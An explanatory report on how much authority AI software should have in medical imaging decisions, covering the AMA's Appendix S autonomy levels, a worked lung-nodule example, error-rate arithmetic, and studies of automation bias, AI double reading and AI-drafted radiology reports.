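# Should AI Recommend or Carry Out Clinical Actions? Staff Approval in Medical Imaging Decisions

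## The steps of an imaging decision and the levels of AI authority

Artificial intelligence (AI) software in medical imaging analyzes X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Depending on the product, it marks suspicious spots, measures them, drafts a report, or proposes the patient's next step in care. Normally a clinician must accept the output before it takes effect, usually by signing a report or an order. Hospitals call this approval, or sign-off.

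Software can also recommend an action for a clinician to carry out, act unless a clinician cancels in time, or act first and have clinicians review the results afterwards. The same choice arises with software that renews prescriptions or sets insulin doses, but imaging has the most evidence on how these arrangements perform. Supporters of requiring approval argue that clinicians know things about a patient that the software does not. People who want less of it answer that approval takes time and delays care, and that busy staff tend to accept what the software proposes even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. Part of the disagreement comes from treating "the imaging decision" as one decision, when a single scan involves a series of them.

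### From the request to the follow-up

Suppose a 58-year-old woman, a former smoker, has been coughing for two months. Her chest X-ray was unclear, so her family doctor requests a CT scan, which builds cross-sections of the chest from many X-ray measurements. The doctor approves this first step by signing the request. Even at this step, software might suggest a test that fits the symptoms in the record, or warn that the patient had the same scan in the spring.

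Someone then has to decide whether the scan is warranted, a step that radiology departments call justification. CT exposes the patient to radiation, which slightly raises her later risk of cancer, and scans also find harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests. The expected benefit has to outweigh both. In much of Europe, the decision belongs to either a radiologist (a physician who specializes in reading images) or a radiographer (the professional who operates the scanner) who follows written rules. In the United States, the requesting doctor has more of the responsibility, and the patient's insurer can often refuse to pay. AI can compare the request with referral guidelines and separate the plainly justified scans from the doubtful ones.

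The next step is choosing the technique. A radiologist decides how much radiation to use, how thin the slices should be, and whether to inject contrast, an iodine solution that makes blood vessels stand out. For routine scans, a radiographer makes these choices from a standard list. Contrast can harm a patient who is allergic to it, but a scan without it can miss what the doctor is looking for. Software can propose a technique based on the wording of the request and the patient's blood results.

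During acquisition, the radiographer checks the patient's identity, positions them, runs the scanner, and either accepts the images or repeats them. Machines have long acted at this step without anyone approving each adjustment. For example, a modern scanner changes its X-ray output as it passes from the shoulders to the thinner parts of the chest. Few people object, surely in part because the radiographer sees the images within seconds.

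The radiologist then reads the scan, going through several hundred slices and comparing them with older scans. AI can mark possible nodules, measure them, or move the scan up the queue. After the reading, the radiologist dictates a report or edits a draft, then signs it. The reading is separate from the report, which other people act on, so software could in principle judge the images without having the power to issue a report.

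The last two steps happen mostly outside the radiology department. Radiologists telephone about dangerous findings, and other results go to the requesting doctor's inbox and often to the patient's online account. Software can also send its own alerts. The family doctor decides what to do about the findings. If she wants another scan, she writes another request, which starts the process again. Failures at these steps tend to go unnoticed. For example, a report recommends a repeat scan, nobody orders it, and nobody learns of the omission until the patient is ill. One of the more obvious uses of AI in the pathway, although it involves reading no images, is therefore to search old reports for such recommendations and check whether anyone acted on them.

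### Sensitivity, specificity and negative predictive value

Before a hospital hands any of these steps to software, it needs to know how often the software errs and in which direction. In an invented example, a program reads the chest scans of 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease it is checking for.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 45 | 190 | 235 |
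| Software clears the scan | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, here 760 of 950, or 80%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are healthy, here 760 of 765, or 99.3%.

That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends partly on how many patients have the disease. A program that cleared all 1,000 scans without analyzing them would have a negative predictive value of 95%, because 950 of the people are healthy. The figure also varies between hospitals. In a lung clinic where 300 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would miss 30 people and correctly clear 560, for a negative predictive value of 94.9%. Developers can usually raise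 sensitivity by lowering the score at which the program flags a scan, but specificity then falls.

What the software is allowed to do determines which of these errors cause harm. If no human reads the scans that it clears, the harm falls on the five patients it missed. If every flag automatically triggers a further examination, 190 healthy people undergo one, about four in five of everyone flagged. If a radiologist must approve each result, the harm depends on how many of the software's errors she notices, which the table does not show.

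### Appendix S and its revision

One detailed vocabulary for dividing work between software and physicians comes from American billing. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that clinicians and hospitals in the United States use to tell insurers what services they provided. CPT codes describe a physician's work, and payment reflects the time, skill, mental effort and stress involved. When software began to do some of this work, an AMA workgroup needed terms to describe the software's part. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) describes how the workgroup drafted a taxonomy, which the CPT Editorial Panel accepted in September 2021. The taxonomy took effect as Appendix S in January 2022, and the Panel accepted a substantial revision in May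 2026. The appendix guides people who apply for new codes. It does not license products or determine who must sign what by law.

Both versions sort software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. The original wording, which AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) still used, classified software by what it did. Assistive software detected clinically relevant data without analyzing them; for example, a program might circle a possible nodule. Augmentative software analyzed or quantified data to produce clinically meaningful results, such as an estimate of coronary blood flow calculated from a CT scan. In both cases a physician still had to interpret the output and write the report. Autonomous software interpreted the data and reached conclusions with no physician involved at the time. The AMA's example was software that reads retinal photographs to check for diabetic eye disease.

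The AMA's revised *CPT Appendix S* classifies software by its output and the role of that output in care. Its central term is the derived parameter, meaning an index, a score or a classification. Assistive software produces no derived parameters. Augmentative software produces one that differs in kind from the input, and adding, averaging or measuring is not enough. The applicant should also validate the parameter, either by showing that it is equivalent to a measure already in clinical use or, for a new one, by showing that it affects how clinicians manage patients. Augmentative software no longer always requires a separate physician's report, since its output may feed into a consultation or surgical planning. Autonomous software has to derive parameters, interpret them and reach a definitive diagnosis or a recommendation for specific management. It must also report the parameters so that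 a physician can see the basis for the conclusion.

Reporting a "likelihood" of disease could have supported a program's claim to the top category, autonomous, under the original text, but under the revision such output may belong in the bottom category, assistive. The original gave "likelihood of pathophysiology" as an example of a conclusion that autonomous software might reach. The revision treats "likelihood of" as a phrase typical of assistive output.

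Within the autonomous category the AMA distinguishes three levels, and here the subject turns from what software concludes to what it may do.

| Level | Original wording (2022) | Revision (May 2026) | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Offers diagnoses or management options; a clinician must act to implement them | Recommends a definitive diagnosis or specific management; a clinician's judgment implements or rejects it | Recommend |
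| II | Initiates options, with an alert or a chance to override; may still need a clinician's action | Recommends management and must leave a reasonable opportunity to cancel the impending action beforehand | Act unless stopped |
| III | Initiates management; a clinician must take the initiative to contest it | Initiates management automatically; it continues unless a clinician intervenes, and clinicians review performance | Act and be reviewed |

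The levels differ in what happens if the clinician does nothing. At Level I, nothing happens to the patient. At Level II, the action goes ahead once the time for objecting runs out, and at Level III, it has already begun.

The revision makes that test easier to apply, because the original was muddled in two places. Frank and colleagues described Level I software as offering management options, but their summary table listed only interpreting at Level I, with recommending added at Level II and acting at Level III. In the revised text, recommending clearly starts at Level I. Under the original Level II, a clinician's action "may" also have been necessary to implement the software's choice. A product that waits for a clinician to act is hard to distinguish from Level I, so the Panel did well to drop that provision. At Level III, the Panel added a duty to review performance, typically across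 many interventions, to judge whether treatment is meeting its goals. The original required only that physicians be able to contest an action.

The AMA's definition of Level II is still somewhat loose. The AMA no longer states that Level II software initiates anything, so a reader has to infer it from the phrase "impending action". It also does not define a reasonable opportunity, beyond giving an alert as an example. An alert that leaves ten minutes at three in the morning and one that leaves two weeks would both fit the definition, though they give clinicians very different amounts of control.

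### One lung nodule at three levels

Suppose the coughing woman's CT shows a 7-millimeter solid nodule in the upper part of her right lung. Most nodules this size are scars or small lymph nodes, but a few are early cancers, and growth over time is one of the most useful signs for telling them apart. The 2017 guideline from the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, recommends a repeat CT after 6 to 12 months for a single solid nodule of 6 to 8 millimeters found by chance. In this example, software finds the nodule, measures it, classifies it as solid, applies the guideline and determines that she needs another CT in six months. It does all this without human help, and these steps are identical in the three versions that follow.

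At Level I, a draft request for the scan appears in the family doctor's inbox, and no appointment exists until she signs it. She remembers that another hospital scanned this patient four years ago and saw the same nodule at the same size. A solid nodule that has not grown in four years is very unlikely to be cancer, so she rejects the request and spares the patient an unnecessary scan. Defenders of approval describe it working this way. But the doctor might be on leave or have 200 other messages, in which case a patient with a new nodule waits for a scan that no one has ordered.

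At Level II, the software enters the request, reserves a date six months away and alerts the doctor that she has two weeks to cancel. If she does nothing, the scan goes ahead, whereas at Level I it would not. If she remembers the old scan and sees the alert, the outcome is the same as at Level I. If she overlooks the alert, a patient with an old, stable nodule gets an unnecessary CT, but a patient with a new one gets the scan she needs.

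At Level III, the software books the appointment immediately and sends the patient a letter. Every month, a radiologist checks how many bookings were appropriate and how many led to a diagnosis. The family doctor can still cancel, but nobody has to review the booking before the letter arrives. A monthly review could well show that the software ignores scans from other hospitals. By then, the software may have called back forty people who did not need to come, and only those whose appointments are still ahead can avoid the visit.

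The software at Level III takes on more than follow-up. The next scan begins with a request and a justification, so the software has also requested a dose of radiation and decided that it was warranted, two steps that people took at the start of the pathway. A hospital can choose different levels for different proposals. It could let routine repeat scans go ahead unless a doctor objects, and hold every proposal for a biopsy until a doctor signs.

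### Automatic reading without authority to act

The Level I version of the nodule software reads a scan from start to finish without a person, but it cannot even book an appointment. The revised Appendix S allows for this combination. In its definitions, the AMA limits "automatically" to the algorithm's work in getting from input to output. The levels separately govern whether anything then happens to the patient.

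The retinal examination is a real case. Its code, 92229, originally began with the word "automated" because the Panel had no precedent for another term. In February 2022 the Panel replaced it with "autonomous". Frank and colleagues use chest imaging to explain the objection to "automated". A hospital's image archive may compute three-dimensional volumes for every chest CT, although they have an established clinical use in only some of those patients. The computation is automatic, and no one has judged whether each patient needs it. For the retinal examination, no physician has to interpret the photographs or write a report. Even so, the revised appendix places it at Level I, according to the table that accompanies National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. The software makes the diagnosis, and a clinician decides what to do about it.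 The National Law Review advises hospitals not to take "autonomous" to mean that no human oversight is necessary, since other laws may require it.

The Level I label can also understate what the software does. If the result of a retinal examination goes out and no human has read the images, the software has effectively issued a report by itself, which specialists call autonomous reporting. It is still Level I because the AMA's levels concern follow-up, where diagnosis leads to management, and the software has no authority at that step. People rarely contest a recommendation of "normal, no action needed", so a chest X-ray program that released reports of normal films with no radiologist involved could have a good deal of power over patients and still rank low on this scale.

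A system can also have authority with almost no ability to read images. A short script might book a repeat CT whenever the word "nodule" appears in a report, without analyzing the scan itself. If a hospital lets that script run unattended, it has more authority to act on patients than the retinal software does.

### Disputed boundaries

That script points to a weakness in Appendix S that Bruce Quinn, a physician who works in strategy consulting, has criticized all year. In Discoveries in Health Policy's *Some Thoughts on the Revisions to AMA Appendix S for Software-Intensive Services* (2026), written while the revision was still in draft, he argued that the three categories combine several unrelated things: detection, the generation of parameters, interpretation, the physician's involvement, and actions that a machine initiates. He suggested giving 20 or 30 real products to four experts and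 measuring how often they sorted them alike. He expected agreement to be "distressingly low" and complained that nobody had the data. By September, the Panel had accepted the new text and was about to meet on a proposal to bring it into the application process for new and changed codes. Quinn wanted the appendix fixed first. In Discoveries in Health Policy's *AMA's Appendix S* (2026), published that month, he argued that a simple decision tree of three questions fails under the present definitions. He proposed neutral, numbered classes with mutually exclusive rules, a test of the classes before publication, and a separate scale for human control.

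The nodule software shows what he means. A circle around the nodule is assistive, and a malignancy score is augmentative. But the AMA lists "risk for" among the phrases of assistive software and "risk scores" among the outputs of augmentative software, so a screen that reads "risk for malignancy: 12%" could fit either category. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026) compares the old and new texts. Quinn had two chatbots write it, so it needs checking, but it contains a similar case that does hold up. Software that estimates the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram is the AMA's standing example of an assistive service, yet an estimate computed from a raw tracing looks very much like a derived parameter.

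Applicants are already bringing products in this border area to the Panel. At the May 2026 Panel meeting, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and several other radiology societies proposed new temporary codes for an AI malignancy risk score based on imaging data. The Panel recommended that they refine the proposals further and resubmit them.

The AMA's own account of the revision, *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, is more favorable. It acknowledges that applicants and reviewers had trouble telling the categories apart, especially assistive and augmentative, and that physicians wanted to know when they had to interpret an output and when it could stand alone. In response, the Panel redrew the category definitions, formally defined "derived parameters", "clinically meaningful" and "automatically", and replaced "machine" with "software output(s)" throughout.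 Over several months, a committee consulted dozens of interested parties, including insurers, medical societies, the Food and Drug Administration and the federal agency that runs Medicare. Richard Frank, who co-chairs that committee and is the first author of the 2022 paper, cites the 43 codes that the Panel has classified with the taxonomy as a sign of its success.

Forty-three codes show that people use the categories, but not that two reviewers would put the same product in the same category, which was Quinn's question. The kind of test he described would be inexpensive. His criticism of the lower boundary seems right, and the new definitions have mostly moved the problem rather than solved it. The three autonomous levels are better defined, since each makes it fairly clear what happens when the clinician does not respond.

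The more serious fault is that the scale's two parts measure different things. The steps from assistive to autonomous measure how much the software concludes, while those from Level I to Level III measure how much it may do. Joining them wrongly implies that an augmentative product always has less authority than an autonomous one. If a hospital writes a rule that books a CT whenever an augmentative malignancy score passes 10%, the score triggers action on patients, while the "autonomous" retinal result has no effect until a clinician acts on it. The score and rule together could be classed as a Level III service, but then the classification depends on what counts as part of the product, and a vendor and a hospital may disagree about that. Quinn's proposal to grade human control separately would remove this problem.

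The labels also matter for billing. The AMA has proposed a further billing framework, "clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses", under which hospitals could charge for outputs that algorithms generate with no physician involved at the point of care. According to the National Law Review, autonomous services stand to be the most affected. Nursing organizations oppose the plan, and one of their arguments concerns authority as much as pay. Software at any of the three levels creates work for someone, and they argue that nurses answer the alerts, carry out the recommendations and watch the patient afterwards, while only the algorithm's part would earn revenue.

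### What makes a level acceptable

A hospital cannot tell from a billing label which level of AI authority it should allow. The AMA addressed that question more directly on October 13, 2026, in a non-binding framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out clinical tasks as well as answering questions. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the AMA wants providers to define what the software may do and who oversees it, review it more rigorously when a failure would be more serious, and adjust its authority as evidence accumulates. Abu Dhabi's health regulator published its own framework the same month. As Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026) describes it, the regulator will judge an AI system against each clinical activity it would perform, ask for stronger evidence as the scope widens, and require physician oversight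 throughout. It has left the thresholds to later standards.

Both approaches need some way of ranking actions by risk, and much of that ranking depends on the action itself. The first consideration is whether anyone can undo it. Staff can easily cancel an appointment six months away until the morning of the scan, but they can't undo the radiation from the scan. A biopsy needle that collapses a lung does worse harm. Reports fall in between, because a radiologist can correct one, but a surgeon may already have read it.

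When software detects probable bleeding in the brain, every minute spent waiting for approval may harm the patient, which favors letting it alert the stroke team immediately. But the urgency also leaves doctors no real chance to object, so a system designed to act unless stopped will in practice act first and be reviewed afterward. By contrast, the lung nodule follow-up is months away, so the system can give a doctor two weeks to object with almost no risk to the patient.

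Missing a needed follow-up scan can do more harm than ordering an unnecessary one, because doctors may find a cancer a year late. An unnecessary repeat CT exposes the patient to a small dose of radiation, takes up a morning and causes some worry. Software that is allowed only to add scans, not remove them, can't cause a missed follow-up, but at 190 false alarms per 1,000 people the harm from unnecessary scans would add up.

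People most easily forget to consider whether anyone would notice a mistake. A patient who receives a letter about a scan she does not expect will often telephone, and her doctor may recognize the error then, but patients do not telephone about appointments that were never made. This counts against letting software close a case, clear an image or cancel a follow-up on its own, even where its error rate is no higher than it is for booking, because the errors go unnoticed until someone becomes ill. Later review is also less effective for these errors. Staff who audit the bookings each month will find the unnecessary ones, but they will find the missing ones only if they also check a sample of the patients for whom the software took no action.

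By these standards, software could reasonably book a repeat CT for a small nodule unless someone stops it, provided the alert goes to someone who will see it. The case for letting software decide, unless stopped, that the same nodule needs no follow-up is much weaker, even though it may use the same measurement and guideline for either decision.

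## What a clinician's approval catches and what it misses

At Level I, a wrong AI output takes effect only if a clinician accepts it. Two rates measure how well this review works. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the clinician corrects. The wrong-overrule rate is the share of correct outputs that the clinician changes to something wrong.

In the invented example of 1,000 chest scans, the program was wrong about 195 people and right about 805. Suppose a radiologist reviews every result and corrects 117 of the errors, a catch rate of 60%. She also changes 40 of the correct results to wrong ones, a wrong-overrule rate of about 5%. Those 40 new errors offset about a third of her corrections, even at that low rate, because she sees about four correct results for every wrong one. Anyone setting a rule about which cases need approval therefore has to consider both rates.

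A single catch rate can also mislead. Of the 195 errors, 190 were false alarms and five were cases of missed disease. A radiologist who dismissed every false alarm but found none of the missed disease would have a catch rate of 97%.

Measuring either rate takes a lot of work because someone has to determine the correct answer for every case, including those where the reader and the software agree. Studies in working hospitals more often count how many of the software's outputs radiologists accept, which is easier but much less informative.

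### Where the human check goes

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ways clinicians work with AI output. In a sequential workflow, the clinician reads the case before seeing the output, then decides. In a concurrent workflow, the output is available from the start. Reading first lets the clinician form her own opinion, and if she records it, the hospital can later see what the software changed. Sequential reading also takes at least as long as reading without software. Concurrent reading can be quicker, but Jia and colleagues warn that an early suggestion may anchor the clinician to one diagnosis.

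In two other arrangements, software does more of the work. It can draft a report for a radiologist to edit and sign, or make a decision that a clinician then approves or vetoes.

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) presents the results of Shared CAIRE, a York project that compared five ways of using AI and a version without it in mock consultations. Twenty-one hospital doctors each worked through three cases, either all about starting insulin or all about advising a cesarean section. The AI was simulated, using answers the researchers had written in advance. In each specialty, its advice followed clinical guidance in one case, contradicted it in another, and oversimplified the third, which was ambiguous.

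The doctors generally preferred the version that gave relevant facts, such as the risk of uterine rupture, without a recommendation. Bare recommendations made them uneasy, partly because they couldn't tell whether the software had accounted for what the patient wanted. One doctor disagreed with a recommendation that matched the guidance and felt uncertain for the rest of the consultation.

In the approve-or-veto version, the AI talks to the patient and they agree on a treatment. The doctor then either signs off or rejects the decision and arranges an ordinary consultation, which makes approving the easier choice. One doctor found this version reassuring in a case where the AI was right. In another version, the AI spoke to the patient before the doctor did and wrongly settled on insulin. The same doctor said a patient who arrived knowing the plan could make the job harder, because the doctor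 would have to backpedal.

Twenty-seven outside clinicians read transcripts of the consultations and agreed with the outcome 73% of the time. That figure pools all the arrangements, so it can't show which one let the fewest errors through. Shared CAIRE is useful evidence about what doctors find workable, but it is a small simulation without medical images, and doctors' preference for an arrangement doesn't show that it helps them catch errors.

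Software can also check a clinician's report after she signs it. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested this on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The program flagged 5,289 X-rays that appeared to show findings missing from the signed report. A radiologist employed by the vendor reviewed the flags in less than five hours, at about three seconds each, and kept 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of those as clinically relevant misses: 25 lung nodules, six small pneumothoraces (air leaks around the lung) and four consolidations (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces). One of the nodules was a metastasis in a 63-year-old patient with ovarian cancer, whose X-ray a radiologist had reported as normal.

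In this order, the AI cannot influence the radiologist's first reading or interrupt it with false alarms. It raised about 151 flags for every confirmed miss. The result still depends on how many real misses a second person catches when reviewing those flags. The vendor's radiologist dismissed 5,242 of them without access to older images, and the hospitals reviewed only the remaining 47, so the true number of misses could be higher than 35.

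### Accepting and overriding AI in routine practice

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied concurrent reading on a much larger scale, using CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung that can kill quickly without treatment. Their data cover 117,063 scans at eight sites of one American health system, signed by 389 radiologists. The sites adopted an AI platform between August 2019 and July 2022, and about 63,000 of the scans were taken afterward.

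The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared this platform, like several others for the same condition, as decision support, which leaves the final assessment to the radiologist. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert with the suspicious region highlighted. In practice, the alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so it served as a second opinion during the reading and rarely changed the order of the queue.

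Radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none. The few disagreements over negative results suggest that radiologists weren't simply accepting them. They diagnosed a clot despite a negative AI result in 1.6% of all scans, and those scans account for about 15% of the clots they diagnosed while using the software. If most of those diagnoses were right, letting the software clear scans alone would have missed many treatable patients.

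Radiologists rejected 30% of the positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly leveled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three explanations: radiologists learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, they stopped checking as carefully, or the hospital's incentives and fear of liability made it safer to agree. Acceptance data alone cannot separate these explanations, because rejections would fall if staff were learning to use a good tool and also if they were giving up on checking a bad one.

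Radiologists also varied widely around this average. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost no positive flags, while the most skeptical 5% rejected about half. Women accepted 88% of positive flags and men 82%. Neither years of experience nor working at night made a clear difference.

The researchers also recorded how often radiologists hovered over the highlighted image before signing. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with the software most often, at 91%. Agreement was about 81% both among those who rarely looked and among those who looked at nearly half. The researchers suggest that those who rarely looked ignored the software, while those who looked most often examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. If so, a manager who monitors only override rates may be unable to tell these two groups apart.

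Repeat scans are only weak evidence of who was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan was analyzed with AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software had missed or not flagged, the radiologist and the software both found no clot on 54% of the repeat scans. Where the radiologist had rejected the software's flag, both found no clot on 65% and both found one on 31%. These percentages appear to be based on about 48 and 26 patients. Clots also shrink with treatment, and new ones form. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one on only 36% of repeat scans, so a negative repeat scan is weak evidence about whether the original diagnosis was right.

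The number of these scans that each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, but other outcomes were mostly steady. The average time from order to diagnosis rose only from 3.57 to 3.72 hours, and patient mortality was roughly unchanged. These results are reassuring about the system as a whole, but the time to diagnosis includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone looked at an image. Staffing and the mix of patients also changed over the same years.

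### What happens when the AI is wrong

An experimenter can measure the true catch rate by deliberately giving readers wrong advice. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023). According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

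When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, and very experienced readers 45.5% (the catch rate). When the suggestion was correct, readers in every group still chose a wrong rating for about a fifth of the mammograms (the wrong-overrule rate), though some of those ratings may have been off by only one step.

A smaller experiment qualifies the result for experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. Some marks falsely flagged harmless variations in the arteries. The table shows how often readers rated the falsely marked cases as entirely unremarkable, alongside the mammography results.

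| Experience of readers | Mammograms: catch rate | Mammograms: wrong-overrule rate | Harmless artery variants rated unremarkable, no AI | Same variants, with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 18.7% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false marks did not change how often the most experienced readers gave an unremarkable rating, but they had a large effect on the beginners' ratings. Each aneurysm figure is based on only 30 readings, so "no effect" is a rough estimate. In the column without AI, readers still misread or worried about these variants more than a third of the time, so some of the apparent failure to catch the software's error is due to the ordinary difficulty of the cases. Researchers don't always allow for this. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial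 Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted any answer that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, which would include mistakes the resident would have made alone.

Committing to an answer first does not fully protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct feedback as the whole group did, but lost 9.6 points when it was wrong. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes the same vulnerability among young pathologists and warns that AI assistance can lead to errors that matter for patients.

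Software can also change readers' confidence without changing their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave their reasons for any change. When they changed a rating, the reasons were fairly evenly divided among an overlooked finding, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and something else or unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A department that treats AI output matching a resident's rating as a second opinion should consider that the resident may have become more certain without examining the image again.

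Experience may also help less against errors that hide disease. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, notes that when the AI in the mammography experiment wrongly suggested a lower rating, experts were as susceptible as everyone else. Unlike a false mark, which an expert can examine and dismiss, wrong reassurance gives her no particular place to look.

None of these experiments measures how often clinicians in a real department catch errors. Three wrong suggestions in every ten is a high error rate, and a product that bad would soon lose its users' trust. But radiologists who meet an error once a month may be less ready for it than volunteers who meet one every few minutes. The experiments do show that a qualified person can look at an image and still accept wrong advice about it, and that this happens often enough that "a doctor checks everything" is a weak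 guarantee, especially if the doctor is new.

### Reports drafted by AI

A draft report is a stronger suggestion than a mark on an image. It covers the entire examination, including everything the software classifies as normal, in sentences ready to sign. The radiologist has to compare each statement with the image, delete what is false, and add what is missing. Missing findings are harder to catch because nothing in the text prompts her to look for them.

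*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) evaluated AI-drafted X-ray reports in live care at a 12-hospital system in Illinois from November 2023 to April 2024. The model received the X-ray, a previous film for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. It typically produced a draft within three seconds, which radiologists could load as a template in their usual dictation software. The researchers compared 11,980 reports that began as AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they used the model.

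Reporting took 159.8 seconds on average with a draft and 189.2 without one, a saving of 15.5%. The margin of error on the 29-second difference was 21.5 seconds, so the real saving might be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the model showed no change over the period, so a general speed-up in the department is an unlikely explanation. But the study did not randomly assign radiologists to use drafts, and Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports that the researchers asked for further experiments for that reason.

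Radiologists were clearly doing more than signing the drafts. They made about three word changes for every ten words of draft in the median chest film report, and about six in the median report for other films. Word counts don't show, however, whether an edit corrected a diagnosis or only changed the wording.

Other radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Corrections after signature were equally rare, with 17 among the AI-assisted reports and 16 among the earlier ones. Neither check could reveal a small rise in serious errors. Reviewers agreed only fairly well, and mistakes are corrected after signature only if someone notices them. Topff and colleagues confirmed about one missed finding per 700 chest films. At that rate, the 400 AI-assisted reports in the review would contain less than one missed finding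 on average, and even a doubling would probably escape notice.

In a separate test that clinicians could not see, Huang and colleagues checked whether the same model's drafts could identify unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. Among 97,651 films, 33 contained one that led a radiologist to contact the patient's team, and the system flagged 24 of them. In most of the other nine, the radiologist described the pneumothorax as small or uncertain, while the draft said there was no significant pneumothorax. A tired radiologist could easily miss this error when editing the draft, because the same sentence is correct for almost every other film.

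A draft can also be a completed checklist. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) had two medical students and six residents report 35 bedside chest X-rays from intensive care in three ways. First they wrote free text. Then they filled in a template that grades eight findings, such as fluid around each lung, from absent to severe. Finally they received the template with the AI's grades already entered and changed what they thought was wrong. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

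| Method | Time per film | Agreement with expert panel (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 88 seconds | 0.58 |
| Empty template | 37 seconds | 0.60 |
| Template prefilled by AI | 25 seconds | 0.71 |
| AI alone | – | 0.81 |

The statistic κ (kappa) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement. Prefilling improved accuracy, mostly for the novices. The template accounted for most of the time saved, cutting 51 seconds without AI. The AI saved 12 more, a gain that was statistically clear only among novices. A hospital that wants faster reports could get much of that time saving from a form with drop-down menus.

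The last row gives less support to approval. Readers would have scored 0.81 if they had accepted every grade without looking, but after editing they scored 0.71. They may have corrected some errors, but on balance their changes moved the reports away from the expert panel, so the wrong changes outweighed the corrections. Khoobi and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that readers engaged critically with the template, which is true, but that engagement made the reports worse.

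This result may not generalize. The readers were students and residents, and the researchers had told them that the AI was a work in progress and might make mistakes. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* says that six of the eight reported low trust in it, and that everyone used the three methods in the same order on the same films. By the third session, they had already seen each film twice. The network had also been trained on that hospital's own reports, which probably helped it predict how local experts would distinguish "mild" from "moderate". Senior radiologists using a weaker program could easily show the opposite pattern.

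A second clinician can check the one who edits the AI's draft. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists either edited AI drafts or wrote their own reports on the same patients, and a senior radiologist revised and finalized the reports before release. The edited drafts averaged 4.36 for quality, against 4.12 for the reports written from scratch. The gain is modest, and having two radiologists work on each report takes more physician time than most departments can spare for a chest X-ray.

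Unedited AI drafts come close to radiologists' own reports in some comparisons. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted AI reports in 70.5% of ratings and radiologists' reports in 73.3%. Readers therefore objected in more than a quarter of ratings, whether AI or a radiologist wrote the report. When a clinician overrides an AI, either one may be wrong, and it takes independent evidence to tell which was right.

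### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

The usual argument for approval is that people and software make different mistakes, so each can catch the other's. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* calls this complementarity and gives an example from prostate MRI. Sixty-one readers from 17 countries assessed 360 examinations with and without AI. With AI, their sensitivity for significant cancer rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Improving both is impressive because raising one usually lowers the other.

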